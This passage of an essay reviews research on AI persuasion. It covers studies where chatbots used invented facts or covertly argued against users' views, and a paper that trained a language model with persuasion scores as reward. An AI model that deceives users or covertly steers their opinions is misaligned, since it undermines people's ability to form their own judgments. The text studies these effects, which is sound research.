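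A chatbot told to be accurate may also avoid misleading interpretations, so the instruction probably limited its explanations as well as its facts. A cleaner test would give the chatbot a fixed list of true facts and ask it to make the best possible case for the conspiracy using only those.

False facts seem to matter less in ordinary politics. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues told one chatbot to use invented information, and it was no more persuasive than one told to use facts and evidence. This may be because most policy debates have plenty of true facts on both sides, while a false conspiracy theory has few in its favor.

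Any effect may also be much smaller outside experiments. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against the participant's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation. Both chatbots could use facts and interpretations, so the study doesn't separate their effects. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more generally that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world.

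The stealth result is less reassuring about personal advice. A chatbot that waits for a policy to come up may get few chances to argue, but people who ask what their own test results mean have already raised the subject and want an explanation.

When AI systems change people's opinions in experiments, those opinions also tend to move back over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, typically ten months after the conversation, an initial effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. People who had adopted a new model might have used it to interpret later news, which should have helped the effect last. But rival explanations could have displaced the model in the meantime, so the decline doesn't show that people never adopted one.

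### Tests that assume information

Researchers who measure AI persuasion with Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory face a similar problem. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, one language model, the sender, argues for a claim from a collection of human debates. Another, the receiver, rates its position on the claim on a seven-point scale from strongly opposed to strongly in favor. The sender's score is how far the receiver's position moves toward the sender's. As the sender, DeepSeek-R1 moved one receiver by an average of 0.23 points in a single round and 1.27 points over three.

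The paper also used this score as a reward to train a much smaller sender. The sender's average gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points, and it also improved against two receivers that were not used in training. Rewarding a system for persuasion can therefore make it more persuasive, at least to other language models.

The score doesn't show how the sender persuaded. A sender that was good at reinterpreting known facts could get the same score as one that was good at choosing new ones, because the test never holds the facts fixed while varying the interpretation. The paper sorted the messages by strategy, and the most common strategies were evidence, credibility and impact. But a message that counts as evidence may contain a new fact, a new interpretation of a known one, or both.

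The theory gives a reason to doubt that all of the movement came from information. An ideal Bayesian receiver's beliefs can't rise on average, though its stated position could, because a seven-point scale has thresholds, like the judge's threshold for convicting. But a receiver that moves toward whatever it is told would also produce a gain, which would count as successful persuasion. In a check of 149 conversations, 45 people judged the receiver's changes of position to be generally reasonable, but this doesn't show whether it was responding to facts or to explanations.

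### Separating advice from explanation

Batmanov and Galaty designed their registered experiment to make the distinction missing from these studies. A participant sees a set of data and predicts an outcome. Before she does, she may receive a message from another participant acting as an adviser. Some advisers have seen only the data she has seen, and others know more. Some can send only a recommendation, while others can add a written explanation. Each participant receives different kinds of messages, so Batmanov and Galaty can compare how the same person responds to each.

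The most informative comparison for model persuasion is between recommendations with and without an explanation, from advisers who know no more than the participants. If participants follow the explained recommendations more closely, the difference can't be due to private facts. Comparing unexplained recommendations from better-informed and equally informed advisers shows the effect of extra information alone. The experiment also varies whether the adviser gains from an accurate prediction or has a different interest, which should show whether people discount explanations from someone with a motive to mislead them.

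Batmanov and Galaty will measure how close each prediction comes to the recommendation and whether it matches exactly. They will also measure how accurate each prediction is, to tell whether an explanation helped or misled the person who read it. It will still be unclear whether people who follow a recommendation have adopted the model behind it, since a good explanation may just persuade them that the adviser has thought carefully about the data.

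They planned to recruit 70 to 100 advisers and 100 to 200 people for them to advise. All the advisers are human, so even a clear result would not show whether people respond the same way to an AI's explanations. The registration, last updated in June 2026, includes no results.
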